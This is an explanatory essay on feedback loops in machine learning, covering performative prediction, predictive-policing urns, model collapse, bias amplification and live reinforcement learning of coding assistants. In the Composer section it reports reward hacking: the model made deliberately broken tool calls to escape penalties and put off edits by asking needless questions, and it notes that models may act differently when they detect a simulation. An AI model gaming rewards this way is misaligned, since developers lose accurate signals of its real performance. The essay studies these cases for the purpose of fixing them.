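On a real video site, the position of a video on the page may matter more than the video. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even then, provided some part of the outcome does not depend on the model, like the 10 minutes in the example. The developer adds a penalty for large predictions, δθ², to the squared error. Retraining then gives

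new prediction = (10 + εθ)/(1 + δ)

With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the predictions run 0, 6.7, 12, 16.3 and settle at 33.3 minutes. That is too low, because visitors then watch for 50 minutes. The prediction for a video that would hold visitors for 20 minutes by itself settles at 66.7, so the better video still ranks higher. Hardt concludes that strong feedback preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers.

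Even the ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose another video is worth 8 minutes by itself but benefits more from a prominent position, with ε = 1.3. Its prediction settles at 40, higher than the prediction for the video worth 10. Hardt's equations allow the strength of feedback to differ between videos, and when it does, the final predictions may not rank them by quality. A site can measure the feedback early, though. Without a penalty, ε is the ratio of one change in the prediction to the change before it, so the first three runaway predictions, 10, 22 and 36.4, give ε = (36.4 − 22)/(22 − 10) = 1.2. This assumes that the audience's tastes don't change in the meantime.

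Keeping older data helps with a different kind of instability, in which predictions swing back and forth. Suppose a navigation app predicts that a side road will save θ minutes, and drivers crowd onto it, so the actual saving is 10 − 1.2θ. Retraining on only the latest version's data gives predictions of 0, 10, −2 and 12.4, and the swings keep widening. If the developer instead trains on equal amounts of data from the last two versions, the predictions run 0, 10, 4, 1.6, 6.6, 5.1 and settle at about 4.5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge on a wider class of problems. It does not stabilize the video site, where averaging the last two rounds with ε = 1.2 only slows the growth.

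A weaker guarantee holds without any assumption about how the data respond to the system. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a system approaches stability if it retrains and then chooses at random among its past versions. This guarantee covers the random mixture but not each version on its own. Like any stable point, the mixture may also predict badly.

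### Records only from where the system looks

The video site can measure how long people watch every video, but many systems record an outcome only where they have acted. An employer's hiring model, for example, receives feedback only on the people the employer hired. Perdomo's condition does not directly address these missing outcomes.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that decides where to send police patrols. It represents the software's records as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two areas, A and B. Each day, the software draws a ball, sends the only officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour. An area gains no balls on days when the officer is elsewhere, however much crime it has.

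When crime is equally common in both areas, the urn does not settle at an equal split of patrols. With one ball of each colour at the start, the long-run share of patrols in area A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on which discoveries come first. If patrols discover crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, the software eventually sends every patrol to B, although the correct shares would be about 48 per cent for A and 52 per cent for B.

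B's takeover can be very slow. When the two rates are this close, the urn's average dynamics reduce A's share from a half to a tenth only after B's records have grown about 30-billion-fold. In practice, the patrols would stay roughly where the early records had put them. The takeover is much faster if old records expire, because the total stops growing and each new record counts for more.

Ensign and colleagues included such expiry when they simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The correct share for the district with more crime was 56.7 per cent. When the simulation counted only crimes that patrols discovered, that district's share moved towards 100 per cent over 1,000 days.

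Residents' reports reduce the error because they come from both areas regardless of where police patrol. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, if reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives A a long-run share of 46.4 per cent, close to the correct 47.6. This is a much smaller error than one area getting all the patrols, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

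Their correction is to drop discoveries more often where patrols go more often. After a discovery, someone draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. If x is the share of balls for A, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, the chances of adding a record are

for A: x · λ_A · (1 − x)

for B: (1 − x) · λ_B · x

The factor x(1 − x) is the same for both areas, so their records grow in proportion to their crime rates. Suppose patrols make 90 visits to one area and 10 to the other, and discover crime on a tenth of the visits to each. The software keeps a tenth of the nine records from the first area and nine-tenths of the single record from the second, so on average it keeps 0.9 records from each. This is the reweighting used for the hypothetical patients, except that it discards records instead of giving them less weight.

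The correction also helped in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing system. Ensign and colleagues ran a version of it 300 times for a simulated year, retraining each day on the previous 180 days. With the correction, its predictions fluctuated around the right shares, whereas without it they varied wildly between runs and did not approach the true rates. The developer only has to filter the incoming records and doesn't need access to the software's internal calculations. However, the method can't correct for officers who discover a larger share of the crime in one area than in another, and would treat that gap as a real difference in crime.

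### Learning from one's own samples

A system that generates text or images can also produce its own training examples. Suppose a language model writes "sofa" with probability p and "couch" otherwise. The developer has the model generate 100 uses of either word, counts how many are "sofa", and trains the next version to match that share. If p was 0.5 and the sample happened to contain 54 uses of "sofa", the new p is 0.54. The share in the next sample varies around 0.54, with no tendency to return to 0.5.

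On average p does not change, because a sample is as likely to err upwards as downwards. But the mixture of the two words shrinks. One measure of the mixture is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero when the model uses only one word. A new estimate p′ from n samples has variance p(1 − p)/n, so

expected p′(1 − p′) = p(1 − p) · (1 − 1/n)

With 100 samples, the expected mixture falls by 1 per cent a round and halves in about 69 rounds. Biologists call the same process genetic drift when a gene variant spreads or disappears by chance in a small population. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, gives the same result, a half-time of n times the natural logarithm of 2 for a population with n copies of a gene.

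If the process continues, every such model ends up using a single word. A model that starts with p = 0.3 has a 30 per cent chance of ending with only "sofa" and a 70 per cent chance of ending with only "couch". Someone who averaged over many models would still find "sofa" used 30 per cent of the time and see no bias, although every model had become wrong.

Rare items disappear first. A word that makes up 1 per cent of uses has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 100. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares the process with genetics and notes that rare words, once lost, cannot come back. Larger samples slow the process in proportion, so with a sample of 10,000 the mixture takes about 6,900 rounds to halve. A language model trains on far more text than that, but the speed of loss depends on how many examples bear on a particular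 point, and a model's knowledge of a minor river might depend on a hundred sentences.

A real neural network does not exactly copy the frequencies in its data. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained networks with pure genetic drift and finds that they differ from it by a measurable bias. The networks that generated sequences assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts but also retained spurious items.

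### Model collapse and the value of old data

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the name "model collapse" to the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. A model first loses rare cases, and later produces a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance to the original data. They attribute this mainly to sampling error. Collapse can worsen if the network cannot represent the data exactly, or if training does not find the best version the network could represent.

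They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the real text lowered it from 115 to 34. They then had the model continue each passage in the training set, trained the original best-performing model on those continuations, and repeated the cycle. Later generations predicted real text worse than the model trained on it, but better than the untuned model. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original text, the decline was minor.

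The decline is easier to see in the samples. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a somewhat confused account of church architecture. The ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models generally produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that the first model would almost never have produced.

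Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such experiments throw away the old data each round. Text on the internet accumulates, so they compared replacing the data with adding to it. In the mathematical part of their argument, each model fits a straight-line relationship to data that the previous models generated with some noise. If c is the error of the first model, then after n rounds the expected error is

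replacing the data: c · n

keeping all the data: c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, replacing the data has multiplied the error by 10, while accumulating it has multiplied the error by 1.55. With accumulation, the newest data make up only 1/n of the total at round n, so their noise shifts the fit by 1/n as much as it would with replacement and adds 1/n² as much squared error.

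The original data have to stay in the set to keep the error bounded. If the developer generates a larger set each round but takes it all from the latest model, the error still grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of n. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that, for this kind of model, the error grows without limit with probability one, not just on average, when new data replace the old.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Errors rose when generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when old and new stories accumulated. A model that generates the shapes of molecules gave similar results. With a model of human faces, accumulation only slowed the decline. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.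 The language models were very small by current standards, and the stories used as real data came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiments don't show how much of the variety of human writing would survive.

Accumulation would also stop most of the drift between "sofa" and "couch". If every earlier sample stays in the pool, the expected mixture never falls 1 per cent below its value in the first model. But accumulation also preserves the first model's mistakes and makes them very slow to correct. Hardt calculates how quickly fresh human data would correct them, assuming unlimited samples and perfect training. If a tenth of each training set is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the initial error shrinks by 10 per cent a round and halves in about seven rounds. If the same additions go into a pool that keeps everything, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of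 rounds to the power −0.1, so each further halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds as had already passed.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly studied when these reassuring results hold. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), Barzilai and Shamir showed in 2025 that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain technical conditions. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) extends the guarantees to a wide range of models and data when fresh human data and generated data arrive together and the developer keeps all of it. A 2026 survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data.

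Researchers agree less about how much fresh data is enough. In Hardt's idealised calculation, any fixed share is sufficient, and the share can even shrink slowly. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports instead that small fixed shares are not enough and that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. The difference comes partly from sampling error, which Hardt's calculation leaves out. If people write 10 of the 100 uses of "sofa" or "couch" in each round and choose each word half the time, the model never settles permanently on one word. But its estimate of how often people use each word is typically off by about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for a sample written entirely by people. Whether that counts as preventing collapse depends on how accurate the model has to be.

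Imperfect generation adds a further error. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the models behind many image generators, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Stopping that process early is enough to make successive models drift away from the real data towards a different limit, even with a fixed share of fresh data in every round. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) calculates a minimum error that each round introduces and follows it through later rounds.

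Learning from generated data does not always destroy structure. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that successive learners can settle on a stable, well-organised language. These networks are much simpler than a language model, and by the paper's own account the theory needs extending. A language with regular rules may also be easier to pass on than a collection of unrelated facts, each of which can be lost separately.

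### When the likeliest answer crowds out the rest

Drift has no preferred direction, but a model that always chooses the most likely answer shifts its data toward that answer. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. People have tagged two-thirds of them as nurses. To be right as often as possible, a model should tag every new photograph "nurse". If it tags as many photographs as people already have, the share of nurse tags rises from 67 to 83 per cent, and the next version learns from the combined tags. A model that chose tags at random in the recorded proportions would make more mistakes but keep the share at 67 per cent.

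Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful, with error δ, if the bias of the resulting model always stays within δ of the bias in its training data. "Bias" here can mean any average property of the output, such as the share of nurse tags. Suppose people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k. If δ does not increase as the data grow, the model's bias never moves further from that of the original human data than

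δ · (m + k)/m

Let B be the model's eventual distance from the human data. The model labels a fraction k/(m + k) of the new examples, so the training set's distance from the human data is at most B·k/(m + k). Training can add at most δ, so B ≤ B·k/(m + k) + δ, which simplifies to B ≤ δ(m + k)/m. If the model labels half of the new examples, B is at most 2δ, and if it labels 80 per cent, B is at most 5δ.

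They tested the bound by retraining models on growing sets of data. In an image-recognition task where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of pictures the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Both results were within the bound. Accuracy improved by 1.6 per cent in the first case and 2.4 per cent in the second as the data grew, so a developer watching only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

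Labelling the gender of people in pictures of activities was much less stable. In activities with a female majority, women made up 70 per cent of the human labels, but the first model labelled 90 per cent of the people as female. With this initial error of 20 percentage points, the bound allowed the share labelled female to reach 100 per cent. After 16 rounds, the share was 97 per cent when the model supplied most of the new labels and 95 per cent when it supplied half. In activities with a male majority, the share labelled female fell quickly.

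For language models, the method of choosing words made a large difference. Beam search follows several likely continuations and returns the most probable one it finds. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the more likely options. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete sentences from the web and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The human sentences averaged 0.1 quotation marks. With beam search, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the bound because beam search does not meet the bound's condition. With nucleus sampling, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

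Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which complicates their evidence for model collapse. Beam search prefers likely text, so some of the decline they saw may come from that preference and would have been smaller with random sampling. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled at random, and their models still got worse when generated text replaced the old data, though the decline was faster at a setting that favours likely words. Replacing old data with generated text and favouring likely words therefore both seem to cause decline, and a developer can reduce the second effect by changing how the model generates its training data.

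Amplification can also move a measure in a direction that looks like an improvement. Of the human sentences, 23 per cent were toxic, compared with 14.5 per cent of the first beam-search model's output. Over the following rounds, the toxic share of the output fell to 11.5 per cent. Nobody chose this reduction, and the same process had more than doubled the number of quotation marks.

Taori and Hashimoto overfitted the model to make beam search behave more like random sampling, training it for five times as many steps so that it almost memorised its data. This reduced the final average from 5.7 quotation marks to 0.8, but the coherence score fell from 0.35 to 0.26 and the share of memorised output rose from 11 to 25 per cent. For a model trained on private conversations, the added memorisation and loss of coherence would outweigh the benefit.

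Their bound assumes that the share of model-made data stays constant and that all of the model's output goes back into the training set. In practice, the share may rise quickly when a product becomes popular, and people tend to post the outputs they like. The next version then learns from users' preferences as well as the model's own tendencies.

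## Updating a language model's weights from live use

Training a language model on users' reactions gives it new information about the world each round, which training only on its own output cannot do. The developer deploys a version of the model, collects its outputs, converts users' behaviour into rewards, and updates the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. If the new version passes its tests, it replaces the old one and the cycle repeats.

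### Rewarding a code suggestion

Cursor Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Users accept a suggestion by pressing a key. Sometimes the next edit is unpredictable, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. An early version of GitHub's assistant Copilot used a separate filter, which scored each suggestion using 11 features and hid those that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor's developers instead trained the Tab model itself to withhold weak suggestions.

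Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises the reward will show only suggestions above that threshold. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and other factors.

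The update rule is a policy gradient. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a system chooses its actions. The model acts partly at random, and each recorded action shifts the parameters in proportion to its reward. A positive reward makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Averaged over many records, these shifts point in the direction that raises the expected reward:

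slope of expected reward = average of (reward × slope of log π(a | s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s.

Suppose the model shows a certain kind of suggestion with probability q, and its only parameter is the logarithm of q/(1 − q). The average update is proportional to q(1 − q)(p − 0.25). With p at 0.4, the update raises q, as it should. But the update is about 25 times smaller when q is 0.01 than when q is 0.5, because the model rarely shows the suggestion and so collects few reactions to it. A cautious controller that stops acting also collects little data to learn from.

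The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28 per cent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests, and saw fewer unwanted ones.

### The probability ratio

The formula requires records of actions chosen by the version of the model being updated. After a single update, the existing records come from the previous version. To get new on-policy data, Cursor's developers had to release the updated Tab model and record its actions, which took one and a half to two hours per step.

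A developer who wants to reuse older records can correct for their age with the probability ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

If the old version chose an action half the time and the new one would choose it 60 per cent of the time, ρ is 1.2 and the record gets a weight of 1.2. This is the same reweighting used for the hypothetical patients, and rarely chosen actions can again get very large weights. Long responses make this worse. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1 per cent more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely.

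Developers therefore often compute the ratio for each token and limit its effect. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, use the standard clipped objective, which training maximises:

sum over tokens of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The advantage A measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Suppose ε is 0.2. If A is positive, making the token more likely improves the objective only until ρ reaches 1.2. If A is negative, making the token less likely improves the objective only until ρ falls to 0.8. But if a token with a negative A has become 1.5 times as likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the update still lowers the token's probability. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes, but they can still happen because updates from other records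 can move the same probabilities.

Even when the two versions are identical, ρ may differ from 1 because the programs that serve and train a large model can add numbers in a different order, which produces different rounding errors. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks describes how this affects Cursor's coding agent. The agent is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, for example eight of 384. A difference in the fifth decimal place can change which sub-networks are selected, so that training adjusts one that wasn't used to produce the token. One remedy is to record which sub-networks the served model used and make the training program use the same ones.

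### Only one try

In a simulation, a developer can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the average reward across these attempts as the expected outcome. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and the model succeeds at an easy task 90 per cent of the time and at a hard one 10 per cent of the time. A success then has an advantage (its reward minus the expected outcome) of 0.1 on the easy task and 0.9 on the hard one.

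A real user makes a request once, and the developer cannot reset the user and their project for a second attempt. Without a group of attempts to compare, the developer might subtract the average reward over all tasks from each reward. If that average is 0.5, each success has an advantage of 0.5. This does not bias the average update, but it makes each update noisier, so the developer needs more data for the same precision.

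Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that live training is still inefficient. It uses only on-policy data, so the training hardware sits idle for long periods. In simulated training, the model keeps making new attempts while the trainer works through earlier ones. The developers accept slightly stale data to keep the hardware busier.

Mistakes also do more harm in live use, because they spoil real people's work. And people abandon a bad model, so it gets no feedback to learn from. Cursor therefore first teaches its agent to reason and use tools in simulation, so that live training adjusts a model that already works well. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining, which improves the model's knowledge and coding ability, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

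### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. The computer it works on is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who directs it is much harder. Jackson and colleagues give this difficulty as the main reason for training Composer on real use, an approach they call real-time RL (reinforcement learning).

At the start of each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts the responses into rewards, and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. The developers check the new version for significant regressions with several sets of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, and release it if the results are good. Because the cycle takes only about five hours, the data stay fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues add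 that older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

They tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that persist in the code | +2.28% |
| Users sending a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

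An A/B test is much better evidence than a comparison with last month's figures, because both groups use the product at the same time. But Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not report how many training cycles produced the gains. Cassano declined to describe the reward used to train Composer 2. If the reward for Composer 1.5 included persistent edits and dissatisfied messages, improvement on those two measures shows that training worked as intended, but is weaker evidence that the agent became more useful.

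### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Live training also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In the first, Composer learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls (requests to read a file or run a command). Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by making one on a task it was likely to fail.

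Discarding attempts with broken tool calls gave Composer an incentive to make such calls on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer would succeed at a certain task 30 per cent of the time. A genuine attempt scores −0.4 on average, whereas a discarded attempt counts as 0. Each penalised failure makes genuine attempts less likely and so makes the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely. The developers removed the incentive by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

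The second case was subtler. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, and Tab's reward is designed to favour silence over a weak suggestion. But because of a quirk in Composer's reward, the incentive to put off edits never reversed, however rarely it edited. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. The developers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

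Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to get something done and are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model.

In both cases, though, the reward did not capture what users wanted. A broken tool call might well have annoyed a user, but that annoyance could not affect training while the pipeline was discarding the example. The developers noticed the drop in editing because they were monitoring the editing rate as well as the reward. Developers can also monitor more than the reward in a simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the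 model found a leftover cache file and worked out a deleted function's signature from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both workarounds with its monitoring tools.

The argument is stronger when a hack depends on the simulation. Cassano says models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behave differently in the simulation to get a better reward. Training on real use gives them no simulation to detect. It also provides outcomes that a simulation can only imitate, such as whether a programmer keeps the code. But real users will not expose a hack that pleases them, or one whose harm they never notice.

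### Longer tasks and other developers

Most users respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge finished work. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was shortening its cycle while it looked for stable settings, and would later have to lengthen the cycle again for longer tasks.

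Cursor's later models have moved in that direction. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.7, using reinforcement learning weighted towards problems that take many hours. If users judge only the finished work, a five-hour cycle could end before they have judged many of the tasks started during it. The announcement of Composer 2.5 covers simulated tasks at length but does not mention live training, so Cursor's March 2026 account remains the best public evidence on its live method.

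Other developers can build a similar loop with open-source software. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to train a code-completion model on accepted and rejected suggestions, and recommends releasing the new version only if an A/B test shows a higher accept rate. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a slower cycle in which the developer extracts lessons from a batch of interactions, trains them into the weights on its own servers, and releases the updated model to collect the next batch. The paper predicts that better models will collect better experience, but the cycle could also reinforce a mistake if the extracted lessons are wrong.

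### How old the data can be

Small developers have much less data than Cursor and may need to use it for more than one update. Fallah and colleagues designed CLaaS (continual learning as a service) for this situation. The system stores each attempt in a replay buffer, a temporary collection of recent records, and trains a LoRA adapter on random samples from it. Each attempt stays in the buffer for a set maximum number of updates, called its replay age. The model keeps answering requests during training, and the system loads each new adapter when it is ready.

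The test of CLaaS used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In each of 100 scenarios, the model had to follow a set of rules while a second model tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three attempts per scenario and learned from its earlier results. A program checked whether the rules had held. The untrained model kept to the rules 54.3 per cent of the time against a single attempt and 27.2 per cent of the time against three.

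The scenarios arrived in five groups of 20, and Fallah and colleagues averaged nine trials. "Unseen groups" in the table means groups that the model had not yet trained on:

| Method | Success on unseen groups | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 27.2% |
| Feedback kept in the context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% |

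PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction in place of the missing group average. REINFORCE++ rescales the rewards instead. Self-distillation uses text feedback as well as a score. A slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher, receives the original request and feedback on the model's attempt. Training moves the model's word probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns to respond without the feedback as it would have with it.

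The final figure of 75.2 per cent covers scenarios the model had already trained on, although the attacker could devise new attacks. The 61.2 per cent on unseen groups is therefore a better guide to later use, and it is still more than double the result for feedback kept in the context. The task was hard to learn from context because each scenario combined rules in a new way and the attacker needed only one successful exploit. The rewards also came from a reliable program, whereas users' reactions would be much noisier.

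Replay age made a large difference to the final success rate:

| Maximum replay age, in updates | REINFORCE++ | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 43.9% | 68.4% |
| 50 | collapsed | 75.2% |

Reusing records helped both methods up to an age of 25 updates. At 50, REINFORCE++ became unstable, while self-distillation kept improving. The collapse resembles the instability of a controller that changes its coefficients before the effects of earlier changes have reached its measurements. Suppose each update removes a share g of the error in a parameter θ, but the error it uses is d updates old:

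θ(k+1) = θ(k) − g · (θ(k − d) − θ*)

where θ* is the correct value. Without delay, the error dies away for any positive g below 2. With a delay of 25 updates, g has to be below about 0.062, and with a delay of 50, below about 0.031. A learning speed that is safe at the shorter delay can therefore be unstable at the longer one.

The comparison is only approximate because the buffer mixes old and new records, and the probability ratio and clipping reduce the influence of old ones. A higher maximum age also lets training use each attempt more often, so the collapse may come partly from overfitting to a few attempts. The experiment did not separate this effect from that of the records' age. Fallah and colleagues attribute self-distillation's greater tolerance to its teacher, which provides a slowly changing reference. The teacher moves only 1 per cent of the way towards the current model at each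 update and would take about 69 updates to close half of a fixed gap.

The limit of 25 updates depends on the learning rate and the algorithm, so it is not a general rule. The time taken to reach it also varies between systems. A training step in CLaaS takes 5 to 10 seconds, so 25 steps could take a few minutes, whereas 25 of Composer's cycles would take more than five days.

### Learning from what the user says next

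A message such as "you should have checked the file first" is more informative than a rejected suggestion because it specifies what to do differently. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on such messages from users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The system also learns from the results of the assistant's actions, such as an error message or a passed test. Separate parts of the system serve the model, evaluate its past responses and train it at the same time, so users don't have to wait for training.

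The judge is a language model that extracts two kinds of signal from the message that follows each response. The first is a rating of +1 if the message shows success, −1 if it shows failure and 0 if it shows neither. If the user asks for a change or repeats a request, the judge rates the previous response −1. Because each request gets only one response, the system uses the rating directly as the advantage. The second signal is a hint of one to three sentences, which the judge writes only if the message contains a useful correction. The system adds the hint to the original request and uses self-distillation to move the model towards the response it would have given with the hint.

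Ratings are available for most turns, but hints can show which part of a response to change. Cursor uses a similar method to train Composer 2.5 in simulation. If the agent tries to use a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a list of the available tools at that point. It then trains the model, for that turn only, towards the better choice it makes with the list.

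A hint can also destabilise training by drastically changing the probabilities of some tokens. Wang and colleagues generate three hints and choose the one that best preserves the model's most likely tokens. They also limit how far the hint can change each token's log-probability. In a separate experiment with tool use, responses kept getting longer. By the end, half of them reached the length limit without this safeguard, and a fifth did with it.

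To test personalisation, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users who asked for help with school mathematics. The student wanted plain text without AI-like formatting, the teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". The model trained after every 16 samples. The table shows the average number of sessions before its first response met a user's preference three times in a row:

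| Method | Three users sharing a model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Ratings only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (external memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (external memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Changing the weights was faster than storing notes when the users shared a model, but not when each user had a separate one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the three preferences are related, but a shared model has also received more training data by the time each user reaches a tenth session. The test measured simple features of style, and the simulated users were more consistent than real people would be. Training turned one terse comment, "Correct answer: 189 hours", into several paragraphs of praise and emoji, which met the teacher's criterion but might not suit every student.

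*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies self-distillation to recorded conversations with real people from the WildChat collection, using the user's next message as feedback. The trained models followed instructions better on standard benchmarks without losing other abilities. Because the conversations were recorded beforehand, the experiment did not test what happens when a model's updates change the conversations it learns from next.

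A lasting update also has to apply in the right circumstances. A user who asks for a shorter email may want all emails to be shorter, or only this one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may call for several changes, each suited to different tasks, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. Its method therefore tries to learn both what to change and when each change should apply.

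Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison a model that trains on them directly, and call for stronger filtering of the training data. A personalised model may also store private information in its weights, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

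## When the judge of success is wrong

A system that learns in use needs a judge to decide which of its actions count as successes to learn from. The judge may be a set of software tests, a model that reads users' messages, or a thumbs-up button. When the judge counts a failure as a success, training makes the system more likely to fail in the same way again. Cursor's developers caught the errors in Composer's reward because they were also watching other measures, but no developers are watching a model that trains itself overnight on somebody's phone.

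### How false lessons build up

Suppose a share p of a system's attempts succeed, and the judge accepts successes at rate s and failures at rate f. The share of true successes among the lessons, known as their precision, is then

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a judge accepts 70 per cent of successes and 15.8 per cent of failures, and the system learns from the accepted attempts. If the system succeeds at 20 per cent of its attempts, 53 per cent of the accepted ones are true successes. If it succeeds at only 5 per cent, just 19 per cent of the accepted ones are. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but a worse system produces more failures for the judge to accept by mistake, so failures make up a larger share of what it learns from.

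A stricter judge, with s = 0.59 and f = 0.01, misses more successes but has a precision of 94 per cent at p = 0.2 and 76 per cent at p = 0.05. The ratio s/f matters most, because the judge multiplies the odds of success among the lessons by it. The ratio is about 4.4 for the lax judge and 59 for the strict one.

A system can improve even when most of its lessons are false. If a system that succeeds 5 per cent of the time exactly copies lessons that are 19 per cent true, it will succeed 19 per cent of the time in the next round, then 51 per cent, then 82 per cent. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the GRPO algorithm. In its theory, a model improves if s is greater than f, drifts if they are equal, and gets steadily worse if s is smaller.

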